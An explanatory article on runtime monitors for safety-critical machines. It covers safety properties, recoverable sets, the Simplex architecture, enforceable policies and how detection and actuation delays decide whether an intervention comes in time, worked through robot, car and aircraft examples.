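# The limits of reactive runtime monitors: late detection, incomplete coverage and the speed of safe intervention

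## What a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor is a program or circuit that observes a running system and reports whether a stated property of its behaviour holds. Circuit breakers and anti-lock brakes work on the same principle. A circuit breaker trips when the current grows too large, and anti-lock brakes start pumping when the wheels skid. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) cites both as devices that act when a machine leaves its normal operating range. Software monitors do the same for more complicated conditions in cars, aircraft, robots and AI programs that act on a user's behalf.

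Computer scientists study monitors under the name runtime verification. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues warn newcomers that the field has not settled its vocabulary. Some researchers use "monitoring" for any observation of behaviour, while others use it to imply that the observer also interferes with the system. Safety engineering needs both monitors that only observe and monitors that also interfere.

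### One pass through the control loop

For example, a delivery robot might carry parcels along an upper-floor office corridor that ends at an open staircase. Twenty times a second, its control software reads the sensors, chooses a speed and direction, and sends commands to the motors. At one metre per second, the robot moves five centimetres between readings. A monitor runs inside the same loop and checks one rule, that the robot must stay at least half a metre from the stair edge.

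The monitor receives information about the corridor only as events, the term Bartocci and colleagues use for any observations about the system. The sequence of events from one run is called a trace. Instrumentation, a layer of code or wiring, selects the readings, puts them in order and delivers them to the monitor. A property can refer only to things that appear in the trace, so if the designers leave out the robot's speed, no check on its distance can take speed into account.

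A property is the set of traces that the designers accept, and a specification is the text or formula that describes that set. The half-metre rule accepts every trace in which all distance readings are at least 0.5 metres. Suppose the readings are 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 metres. After each of the first three, the monitor cannot decide, because the robot may still turn away or keep going. The fourth reading breaks the rule, and no later reading can change that, so the monitor gives the verdict "false".

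A monitor observes only the beginning of a run, so it needs a verdict for rules it cannot yet decide. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives monitors three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. A "never" rule cannot be judged true while the robot keeps driving, because the next reading may show a violation. An "eventually" rule, such as "the robot eventually stops", can never be judged false, since the robot might always stop later.

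Engineers avoid this problem by adding a deadline. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command. With the deadline, a monitor can detect a violation, but if it relies on observation alone, it has to wait the full 40 seconds, even if the engine was dead from the start. Some of the delay in an alarm therefore comes from the wording of the property, and a faster computer would not shorten that part.

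Properties range from trivial checks on one sensor to rules for a whole operation. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) starts with bounds (an altitude may not be negative) and frequencies (a barometer must deliver between 9 and 11 readings a second), then moves on to cross-checks, such as whether the altitudes from a sonic altimeter and from air pressure agree. Schirmer and colleagues top their hierarchy with rules such as a geofence, a virtual boundary that the aircraft may not cross (the half-metre rule is a small geofence).

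When the verdict is "false", the monitor has to respond in some way. It can log the event, which helps investigators afterwards but doesn't help the robot in the moment. It can warn a human operator. It can block a single command, so that the robot may reverse or turn but not drive forward. Or it can switch control of the motors from the normal software to a simpler controller that brakes.

### Fault, violation, hazard and accident

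The robot example shows how a fault, a violation, a hazard and an accident differ. Suppose a loose connector makes the wheel sensor miss some pulses. This is a fault, a defect or internal event that can disturb the system's later behaviour. The position estimate now lags 0.3 metres behind the robot's true position. When the estimated distance to the stairs drops to 0.45 metres, the trace contains a violation, which is observed behaviour that breaks the monitored property. By then the wheels are 0.15 metres from the edge, and the robot has been in a hazard for some time. A hazard is a state that can lead to an accident if circumstances are unfavourable. The accident here is the fall down the stairs and any damage or injury it causes.

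Sha and colleagues similarly divide a machine's states into operational states, mishap states (those that bring damage or injury) and hazardous states, which are everything in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance between the operational states and the mishap states, which they illustrate with the distance to the edge of a cliff. For the robot, the designers set this margin at half a metre.

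Any of the four can occur without the next. If the connector comes loose on a day when the robot never goes near the stairs, there is a fault but no violation. A passer-by can also cause a violation by shoving a healthy robot over the half-metre line. A hazard without a violation matters most for safety. A robot that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs one metre to stop from a speed of 2 metres per second. If it is heading for the stairs at that speed and is 0.6 metres from the edge, it has not yet crossed the half-metre line, but it will go over the edge even if it brakes. It has left the recoverable set, the states from which braking can still keep it off the stairs.

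Faults are also typically invisible to the observer in Bollig's account and have to be inferred from their effects. He constructs small abstract systems to show how this can go wrong. In one, faulty and healthy runs produce the same observations forever, so no monitor can tell them apart. In another, every fault can eventually be detected, but there is no upper limit on how many steps that takes. The loose connector could behave like this second case, because on a long blank corridor nothing contradicts the wheel sensor until the robot passes a doorway whose position is on its map.

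### Reporting, intervening and predicting

In the narrow academic sense, a monitor only reports. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) defines a verification monitor as one that does not change the execution of the program it checks. Schwenger also wants a monitor for physical machines to leave normal operation undisturbed, but adds a path back to the controller for when the monitor detects a violation.

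An incident over Arizona in May 2016 shows why that path matters. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit said "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000, while the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. The warnings were correct but had no effect, because the only person who could act on them was unconscious. A separate system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

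A false alarm does much more harm when a monitor intervenes than when it only warns, because the intervention moves the aircraft. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere", "prevent collisions". One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

Auto GCAS is also predictive, whereas the half-metre rule is reactive. A reactive monitor reports a violation only after observing the violating event or state, while a predictive monitor uses a model of the system to report the violation before it occurs. Auto GCAS continually computes the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and acts when that path, with a buffer added, meets the terrain. A predictive monitor on the robot would calculate where the wheels would stop if the brakes were applied now. Prediction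 relies on what the designers already know about the machine. According to VALU3S's *Runtime Verification Based on Formal Specification*, assumptions about a system's behaviour allow a monitor to reach a conclusive verdict before it observes the deciding event. A monitor with a model of take-off could do this for the dead engine on the runway. Either kind of monitor can be designed only to report violations or also to intervene.

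Monitors also differ in when they check. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish offline monitoring, which analyses a recorded trace after the run, from online monitoring, which works while the system is running. Offline analysis can use slow, thorough checks but finds a violation only after the damage is done. An online monitor can run in lock-step with the system, which then waits after every event until the monitor has finished. It can also run separately, which usually slows the system less but lets the verdict lag behind events. In the robot, a slow lock-step check delays the next motor command, while a separate check may report on a position that the robot left several cycles ago.

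### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for a monitor that intervenes is the Simplex architecture. Its primary controller normally runs the system and may be too complicated to verify. Its fallback controller is simple and trusted, and can do little beyond keeping the system safe. A decision module monitors the system's state and chooses which controller drives the motors. Hobbs and colleagues split the decision module into a boundary monitor and the logic that switches controllers. On the robot, the primary controller might be a neural network that steers around people and furniture, and the fallback controller might be a few lines of code that brake in a straight line.

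The developers of Simplex first built it so that engineers could safely upgrade feedback control and radar systems while they were running, even if the new software contained errors. Sha and colleagues illustrate the wider need in industry with a line manager who refused to install a research department's improvement to a plant's yield and quality because the last change to the control code had brought down the whole process. The usual protection, several computers that vote on each output, does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote them, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version makes the system fail. Simplex instead allows two controllers to produce different outputs as long as both satisfy the same safety requirements, much as an oxygen mask keeps passengers alive without reproducing a pressurised cabin. Crenshaw (2008),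 whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes the result as a general technique for combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

The design is attractive because the argument for safety rests on the decision module and the fallback controller, so the primary controller can be a person, a neural network or newly updated software. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the safety mechanism does not get harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification each time they change the primary controller. The standards body ASTM International has adopted the same pattern for unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269-21. The design works only if the switch happens while the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues add that the mechanism should raise confidence in a system, but that engineers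 still need some confidence in the primary controller to begin with.

### Why engineers monitor at runtime

Testing before deployment cannot establish that the robot will never reach the stairs, because it covers only a sample of the situations the robot could meet. Even where the situations are well understood, the amount of testing needed can be impractical. Commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" at a probability of 10⁻⁹, which Hobbs and colleagues interpret as one in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 114 years to log a billion hours, and a substantial change to the software would cast doubt on whether the earlier hours still counted as evidence.

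Model checking, the standard automated method of mathematical proof, establishes that a property holds on every execution of a model. The guarantee applies only to the model, so a valid proof won't prevent a robot from falling down the stairs if the floor is more slippery than the equations assume.

Learned components make both problems worse. The robot's neural network learned from examples what counts as a stair, so its designers have no full specification to test or prove it against. Some researchers have produced neural controllers with safety proofs, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity of these systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. Schirmer and colleagues treat such networks as black boxes and conclude that engineers must monitor their inputs and outputs. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*,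 reach a similar conclusion for vehicles and drones built around large AI models. Testing, proof and careful design still leave what they call a "residual assurance gap", because open environments bring conditions that differ from the training data, perception is uncertain and the models of the world are incomplete.

A monitor checks only what the robot is doing, which is easier than checking everything it might do. As Bartocci and colleagues note, the result therefore covers only the execution observed. The monitor is also another component that everyone has to trust, so engineers prefer to generate it automatically from a specification instead of writing it by hand.

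### Three claims to test

The case for monitoring is strong, but it depends on three assumptions that critics of purely reactive monitors doubt: that the alarm comes in time, that the monitor checks for the right thing and that the computer can keep up.

One criticism of reactive monitors is that the alarm may come too late to prevent the harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet. The robot's half-metre rule leaves ample room to stop at one metre per second, where braking takes 0.25 metres, but not enough at two metres per second. The criticism therefore doesn't apply to every reactive monitor, and its strength in a given case depends on how much room the monitored property leaves to intervene.

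Another claim is that the monitor may not check for the failure that occurs. The stair rule gives no alarm when the robot pins someone against a wall, because nobody thought to write a rule for that. One attempted remedy is an anomaly detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs or behaviour without identifying a particular hazard.

Hardware limits what a monitor can check. Zheng and colleagues accept that some properties take too much computation to evaluate in the time available. Schwenger shows that even a simple rule such as "every request must be granted within one second" can require unlimited memory, because no one knows in advance how many requests will arrive within that second. On the robot, a check that takes 200 milliseconds to analyse a camera image finishes four control cycles late, when the wheels are 20 centimetres closer to the stairs.

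## Why detecting a violation can be too late

The half-metre rule is what computer scientists call a safety property, a requirement that some bad thing never happens. The bad thing need not be dangerous, so "the program never prints a blank page" is also a safety property. A monitor can prove that a run has broken such a rule, but for a moving machine the proof may come too late to prevent an accident.

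### What a finite trace can prove

Formally, a property is a safety property if every trace that violates it starts with a bad prefix, a finite trace whose every continuation also violates the property. The robot's four corridor readings, which ended at 0.45 metres, form a bad prefix for the half-metre rule.

Let P be the set of infinite traces that the property accepts, and let σ<i be the first i events of a trace σ. P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is a number i such that every continuation of σ<i lies outside P. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, credit the intuition to Lamport and the formula to Alpern and Schneider. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) gives the example of a property that accepts only two traces, one all zeros and the other all ones. Any other trace switches digits somewhere, and the events up to and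 including that switch form a bad prefix.

Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues explain in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that finite behaviour can show that a safety property fails but generally not that it holds. Rules with deadlines are an exception. The take-off rule (600 feet within 40 seconds) is a safety property, since 40 seconds without reaching 600 feet is a bad prefix. But if an aircraft reaches 600 feet after 30 seconds, its trace is a good prefix, because nothing that happens afterwards can violate the rule.

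Some traces can never lead to either verdict. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) calls a prefix "ugly" if no continuation can make it good or bad, and counts a property as monitorable in the classical sense if it has no ugly prefixes. Suppose a rule says that the robot must either be at its charger at the second reading or return to the charger infinitely often. If the robot is elsewhere at the second reading, no finite amount of watching can show whether it follows the rule. *If At First You Don’t Succeed*, by Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, likewise notes that a monitor cannot check "always, eventually" rules at all.

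Bollig proves that every safety property is monitorable, meaning that a definite verdict remains possible after any prefix. If every continuation of the prefix satisfies the property, the prefix is good. If some continuation violates it, then by the definition of safety that continuation reaches a bad prefix after finitely many events.

Aceto and colleagues show that, if finite runs count as traces, a monitor can reach the right verdict on every run only for the property that accepts everything and the property that accepts nothing. Such a monitor would have to give a verdict on the empty trace, before anything had happened, and they require that a monitor never retract a verdict. Safety engineers can manage without the verdict "true", but they have more reason to worry about "false", because the theory guarantees that it comes after finitely many events but not that it comes before the harm.

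### From verdict to accident

A monitor that checks only for forbidden states cannot guarantee prevention, because it reports a forbidden state only after observing it. Momentum carries the machine on even if every program on board stops. In some states that are not yet forbidden, no available action will keep the machine out of the forbidden ones. The monitor reports nothing when the machine enters such a doomed state, because no violation has occurred yet.

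Mitsch and Platzer (2018) write in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that, with pure software, it may be enough to monitor the critical property itself, suspend the program when the property fails and let other code handle the error. They call the same approach "fundamentally flawed" for physical systems, because nobody can turn back time and try something else.

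*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) notes that outside AI, methods that correct a system at runtime typically change its behaviour only once the observed trace would start to violate the specification. The survey accepts that most monitors can ignore what the environment might force the system to do, since real environments often behave in ways the system can handle. But it warns that if the system is still learning, waiting until a violation is about to start may leave the correction too late.

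Part of the difficulty is that the definition of a bad prefix covers any continuation, even a physically impossible one. A robot that is 0.6 metres from the stairs and moving towards them at 2 metres per second has not yet produced a bad prefix for the half-metre rule, because the next reading could in principle be 0.7, although no brakes could produce that reading. Basin and colleagues use a version of the definition that counts only the traces in a chosen set, the trace universe. They exclude traces in which time stops, and a designer could also exclude traces that break the laws of motion. The robot's trace would then become a bad prefix for the rule "never fall down the stairs" as soon as the robot could no longer stop in time.

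That verdict would come earlier but would still not help, because "false" would mean the fall was already certain. To prevent an accident, a monitor has to raise its alarm while the verdict on the accident itself is still inconclusive.

### The recoverable set

The latest useful moment for the alarm is when the machine reaches the edge of the recoverable set. To define that set exactly, write F for the set of forbidden states, and x(t) for the state that the machine reaches t seconds after the fallback controller takes over in state x. The recoverable set is then

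R = { x : x(t) is outside F for every t ≥ 0 }.

A state usually has to include speed as well as position. Two robots at the same spot in the corridor may not both be recoverable if one is moving faster.

Robotics researchers describe the other side of the boundary. *Inevitable collision states* introduced that term for states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the system does. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) writes the definition in terms of paths that the vehicle is physically able to follow:

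ICS = { x : every feasible path from x enters F at some point }.

A state is not an inevitable collision state if at least one feasible path from it stays clear of F. The fallback controller follows one of the feasible paths, so a recoverable state is never an inevitable collision state. But a state can be neither. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres from a stationary obstacle, with an empty lane beside it. It needs 25 metres to stop, so a fallback controller that only brakes will hit the obstacle. If the car has to move 2 metres sideways and can accelerate sideways at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 0.7 seconds, or 14 metres of road, so a skilled driver could barely steer round the obstacle. The alarm therefore has to suit the installed fallback controller, and a controller with fewer manoeuvres needs an earlier alarm.

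After a crash, investigators can work out when it became inevitable. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) does this by solving a feasibility problem for each moment, which tests whether any evasive trajectory still exists given the car's position, speed and heading. The method assumes that the surrounding vehicles would not have reacted to the car within the short period it examines, and it uses their recorded movements, which a monitor on the road does not have for the next few seconds.

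The monitor also cannot get the answer from its own trace, because the trace doesn't include manoeuvres that nobody has tried. Achilleos and colleagues discuss a similar gap in software. Suppose a server must never be in a state where receiving a query and closing the connection are both possible. Each run begins with only one of these actions, so a single run cannot reveal a violation, but two runs of the same server can. Nobody can run a car twice from the same point on the road to see whether it would have stopped, so the designers have to supply a model of how it moves.

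### A car that brakes without delay

In the car example, detecting a violation can be too late even if the monitor is perfect. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a fixed obstacle, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and must stay at least 2 metres away. Assume that sensors, computer and brakes all act instantly, although in practice each adds some delay.

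A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs v²/2b = 400/16 = 25 metres to stop, where v is the speed and b the braking rate. A monitor that checks only whether the car stays at least 2 metres from an obstacle gives no alarm until 2 metres remain. If braking begins at that distance, d, the car reaches the obstacle at √(v² − 2bd) = √(400 − 32), or about 19.2 metres per second. The brakes act for about a tenth of a second and remove 8% of the car's kinetic energy.

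To keep the rule, the car has to start braking at 25 + 2 = 27 metres. The results for other starting distances are:

| Distance at which braking starts | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2 m | hits the obstacle at 19.2 m/s |
| 10 m | hits it at 15.5 m/s |
| 20 m | hits it at 8.9 m/s |
| 24 m | hits it at 4.0 m/s |
| 25 m | stops at the obstacle, having broken the 2-metre rule |
| 27 m | stops 2 m away, within the rule |

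Braking slightly late raises the impact speed more than one might expect. A car that starts braking 20 metres from an obstacle has four-fifths of the stopping distance it needs, but it hits the obstacle at 32 kilometres per hour, because a car covers most of its stopping distance while it is still moving fast.

The recoverable set for the 2-metre rule is the set of states where d ≥ 2 + v²/16. When the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and d is between 2 and 27 metres, it complies with the rule but is certain to break it if it can only brake. A faster monitor would not help, because this one already has no delay.

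### Blocking a command before it takes effect

In computer security, some monitors can reach a verdict before the event happens. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* studies monitors that examine each step a program is about to take and terminate the program if the step would break the policy. One of its example policies prohibits sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". In the second state it blocks any send operation, so the message never leaves. This works only if the monitor can intercept every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep within the program.

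He also worked out which policies such a monitor could enforce. The monitor has to judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs. It cannot rely on the program to make up for a bad step later, because the program might stop first. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions mean that the monitor can enforce only safety properties.

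A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property, since too long a wait is a bad prefix, but the monitor cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the program is terminated. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by terminating the program.

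Basin and colleagues turned this observation into a general test by separating controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent, from actions it can only observe. One of their example policies bans logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by blocking logins, even though it can't prevent the failure or the clock ticks. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of a request. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the run still complies, but the fourth tick breaks the policy, and the monitor can't prevent that tick. Under their definition, a policy is enforceable only if every violation can be traced to a prefix that does not end in an action the monitor can only observe.

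By this test, a monitor cannot enforce the car's 2-metre rule by waiting for a violation. A distance reading of 1.9 metres violates the rule, but the monitor can only observe that reading, not block it. Schneider saw no obstacle to using his monitors in safety-critical systems, and he was right about commands that do nothing until they reach the hardware, such as "open the valve". For the car, the monitor would have to block the command to keep driving when the distance is still 27 metres, and it can identify that command as wrong only by calculating the stopping distance.

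### Putting the prediction inside the rule

A designer can do that calculation in advance and replace the 2-metre rule with the condition d ≥ 2 + v²/16. Mitsch and Platzer's method similarly turns a rule that cars must stay one foot apart into a requirement to keep a stopping distance that depends on speed. A monitor for the new rule can be as simple as before. It is reactive in form, because it reads the distance and speed, does one calculation and reports a violation when it observes one. The car stops in time if the monitor and brakes act without delay and the car brakes as well as the designer assumed.

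Their case study of two aircraft shows how much the monitored rule can differ from the original. The original rule is only that the aircraft never occupy the same point. The controller lets the pilot fly straight on only if an inequality combining the other aircraft's position, heading and speed holds. With both speeds set to 1, the inequality is x sin θ − (cos θ − 1)y > 2, where x and y give the other aircraft's position ahead and to the side and θ is the difference in heading. For aircraft flying in opposite directions, this simplifies to y > 1, so they must pass more than one unit apart. The condition also rules out some safe flights. If both aircraft fly in the same direction at the same speed, the left-hand side is zero and the condition fails, although they would never meet.

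Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a policy by enforcing a stricter one. The stricter policy may stop runs that would have done no harm, and in the extreme case it forbids everything.

Computers can derive the stricter rule automatically. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields, monitors that overrule a learning program's choices. To build a shield, an algorithm models safety as a game between the program and its environment and finds the actions that leave the program able to avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly those actions. For machines in continuous time and space, no algorithm can find this most permissive rule in every case, so designers settle for rules that also forbid some safe actions.

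Including the prediction in the rule lets the monitor give its verdict in time to act, but only if the model behind the prediction is accurate. The figure of 27 metres assumes that the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. On a wet road where the tyres allow only 4, the car needs 50 metres to stop. Even if the monitor reports the violation on time and the car starts braking at 27 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 13.6 metres per second.

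Moving obstacles make the model harder to get right. *Inevitable Collision States* (2010), a probabilistic treatment of the concept, notes that the definition requires a model of how the surroundings will change, but in practice only estimates of the obstacles' future paths are available. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* concludes that it is generally impossible to guarantee that a robot will never collide in unknown surroundings with moving objects. It instead offers a weaker guarantee, that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs.

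So whether a monitor counts as reactive depends partly on which property is meant. The 27-metre monitor reacts to a violation of its own rule and predicts a violation of the 2-metre rule. Even a fixed formula can therefore contain a prediction, though some monitors do more and calculate future paths while the machine is running.

### Violations that leave room to recover

Some rules leave enough room to recover even after they are broken. If the car is moving at less than about 5.7 metres per second (20 kilometres per hour), it can stop within 2 metres, so a monitor that waits for the 2-metre rule to be broken will report a violation but still prevent the accident. *The region of inevitable collision* explains that, at low enough speeds, the states from which collision is inevitable are nearly the same as the obstacle itself, and that this region grows dramatically with speed. Under constant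 braking, doubling the speed makes the region reach four times as far from the obstacle.

Slow processes often leave enough time to act after a warning. If a water tank fills by 1% of its capacity a minute and the alarm sounds at 90%, an operator has ten minutes to close the valve before the tank is full.

A fixed margin is based on the worst case its designer had in mind. Whoever set the tank's alarm at 90% had some idea of how fast the tank fills, but if a larger pump later fills it by 20% a minute, the alarm leaves only 30 seconds before the tank is full. A fixed margin can also cause needless interventions. A car that may drive at up to 20 metres per second needs a fixed margin of 27 metres, so even at 5 metres per second it would brake for an obstacle 27 metres away, when it needs less than 2 metres to stop. A margin that varies with speed avoids most of these interventions.

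### Wrong commands and wrong models

Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about what a fallback controller can still repair. Both assume that a model of the machine has been proved safe before the system runs. The proof uses an invariant, a condition J that is true at the start, stays true through every permitted command and the motion that follows, and implies safety. For the car, J could be d ≥ 2 + v²/16. At runtime, the monitor checks whether the model could have produced each new state or command. They define a fallback controller as any program that issues only commands the verified controller could have chosen.

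The theorem on control violations covers wrong commands. Suppose the car is 27 metres from the obstacle and its neural network issues a command to accelerate. The monitor checks the command before it reaches the engine, finds that the model doesn't permit it, and has the fallback controller apply full braking instead. Since J held before the command and braking is permitted, J still holds after the car has moved. The wrong command has had no physical effect, so there is nothing to undo. Schneider's monitors have the same advantage when they block a message before it is sent.

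The theorem on model violations covers cases in which the machine or its surroundings do not follow the model. The monitor can detect such a departure only by measuring its effects after the motion has happened. Suppose J holds in one state and the next measured state doesn't fit the model. Mitsch and Platzer prove that J would have continued to hold if the fallback controller had acted from the earlier state. But by the time the monitor detects the mismatch, the machine has already left that state. The proof also assumes that the motion under the fallback controller follows the model, an assumption that has just failed.

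On the wet road, the car begins to brake 27 metres from the obstacle. If the monitor checks the speed twenty times a second, the model predicts a fall from 20 to 19.6 metres per second by the next check, but the sensor shows 19.8. The monitor detects the discrepancy at that check, about 26 metres from the obstacle. The car needed to start braking at 52 metres to keep the 2-metre rule on this road. The fallback controller can only order the braking that is already under way, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply because the road still does not match the model.

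Designers can cover such cases by building the uncertainty into the model. Mitsch and Platzer allow the physical effect of a command to differ from the intended effect by a bounded amount. If the car's designers allow for braking as weak as 4, the invariant becomes d ≥ 2 + v²/8, the car brakes at 52 metres, and the wet road no longer counts as a departure from the model. However, the car then also brakes at 52 metres on a dry road, where 27 would be enough.

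Imprecise sensors can delay detection further. In another version of the aircraft example, the other aircraft flies at a speed of 0.5 and the sensor may be off by 0.1 either way. Two readings of the same speed can then differ by 0.2, so a monitor that compares only consecutive readings has to accept changes of that size. In the published example, the true speed drifts at steps 6 and 7, but the monitor reports a violation only at step 8, when the change between consecutive readings exceeds the limit. A monitor that keeps a running estimate from all past readings can detect the drift earlier.

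Mitsch and Platzer also tested their monitors in simulation. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors on a water tank, 6% of the steps that raised no alarm were deviations that the monitor had missed.

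## The time between a fault and a completed intervention

The car that starts braking 27 metres from an obstacle stops 2 metres short of it only if its sensors, computer and brakes act instantly. In a real car each takes time, and at 20 metres per second the car travels 2 metres further for every tenth of a second of delay.

### Six stages of delay

The interval from a fault to a completed intervention has up to six stages. The table gives invented but plausible worst-case times for the example car, whose monitor checks the road ten times a second.

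| Stage | What happens | Worst case | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The monitor waits for the next sensor reading | 0.10 s | 2.0 m |
| Computation | The monitor turns the reading into a verdict | 0.06 s | 1.2 m |
| Confirmation | The monitor waits for more readings that agree | none | none |
| Decision | The decision module picks a response and hands over control | 0.02 s | 0.4 m |
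| Actuation | Pressure builds up in the brakes | 0.12 s | 2.4 m |
| Manoeuvre | The car brakes to a stop | 2.5 s | 25 m |

Sampling can take up to a tenth of a second, because a danger that arises just after one reading isn't measured until the next. The detection delay is the time taken by sampling, computation and confirmation, and the intervention time is the time taken by decision, actuation and the manoeuvre.

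The car travels 6 metres in the 0.3 seconds before the manoeuvre begins, so the designers have to trigger the process at 33 metres instead of 27.

If the delay is 1.3 seconds one day, perhaps because the processor is overloaded, the car travels another 20 metres in the extra second before the brakes take hold. It then has only 7 metres left to stop in instead of 27, and it hits the obstacle at about 17 metres per second (61 kilometres per hour).

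An average can hide rare long delays. If the delay is 0.3 seconds in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 1.3 seconds in the other one, the average is 0.301 seconds. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) says that relying on the average case is unsafe and that a fixed worst case is too pessimistic. It instead describes a bound on the probability that a task takes longer than a given time, which engineers can match to the failure rate that the safety goal tolerates. It also says the car should detect a likely missed deadline while the task is still running, early enough to switch to a safe state.

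Missing data can delay an intervention indefinitely. A braking program that runs only when lidar (laser ranging) and radar readings arrive will do nothing if a cable fails and the readings stop. *Maxwait* (2026) describes using a timer to start the program and limiting how long it waits for either sensor. The program then detects a missing reading within a known time and can continue with the lidar alone or report a fault.

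### The timing condition

The worst-case times of all six stages must add up to less than the time from the fault to the harm it would cause if nothing intervened. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls this limit the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI). *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) cites the standard's definition of the FTTI as the minimum time from a fault in such a system to a possible hazardous event.

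The standard's other intervals match the stages closely. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the fault detection time plus the fault reaction time gives the fault handling time, which ends when the system reaches a safe state. The condition is then

fault detection time + fault reaction time < FTTI.

Suppose a faulty controller makes an electric motor pull the steering to one side, and the car could leave its lane 0.5 seconds later. If cutting power to the motor takes 0.3 seconds, the monitor has less than 0.2 seconds to detect the fault. A check that runs every 0.25 seconds is too slow, however accurate it is. The chipmaker Texas Instruments tells users of one of its microcontrollers to choose how often to run checks based on the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI).

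For a braking car, the rule is stricter than necessary. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 33 metres from an obstacle, would hit it after 1.65 seconds without intervention. The delay and the braking together take 2.8 seconds, so the car does not satisfy the rule, yet it stops 2 metres short because slowing down postpones the collision. The exact condition is that a moving machine must begin the manoeuvre before it leaves the recoverable set. In the example, the car takes 0.3 seconds to travel from 33 metres to the edge of that set at 27 metres, which is exactly the time that sampling, computation, decision and actuation need.

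Engineers also have to estimate the FTTI and divide it among components. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says the standard requires this division but gives very little guidance on how to do it. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* says engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. With the faulty steering motor, one engineer might choose the moment a wheel touches the lane marking and another the moment the car gets in the way of traffic, so a monitor could meet the second limit but not the first.

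Every component involved in the response uses some of the available time. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, spreading a function over many small computers adds delay, while moving it to one central computer saves time but creates a single point of failure. For a car with a second driving system as a fallback, *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires every step of the switch to that system to finish within the FTTI.

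Some responses are too slow for emergency braking. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) applied the same intervals to cyberattacks on a car and measured how long the countermeasures took. Restarting a packaged piece of software took up to 1.71 seconds. That may be acceptable for restoring a service after an attack, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 34 metres in that time.

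Designers can also save time by placing the monitor closer to the fault. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) injected faults into a simulated emergency braking system. In one run, the braking controller applied the brakes but failed to report this to the speed controller, which kept the throttle open. The gap to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. A monitor at the braking controller detected the fault well before that. The monitors on the network and at the speed controller never detected it, because both were working correctly on the information they had.

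In a second run, an attacker flooded the car's internal network with messages, which delayed the distance and speed readings sent to the braking controller. A monitor on the network raised the alarm much earlier than one that checked the controller's behaviour. The researchers chose the faults and tested them in simulation, so the results show that a monitor's position can affect how early it raises the alarm, but not how much time this would save on the road.

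### Why designers delay alarms on purpose

The table of stages allows no time to confirm a detection, but skipping confirmation would be unwise in practice. A monitor that checks the road ten times a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in 1% of checks raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A car that braked hard each time would be unusable and would endanger the traffic behind it.

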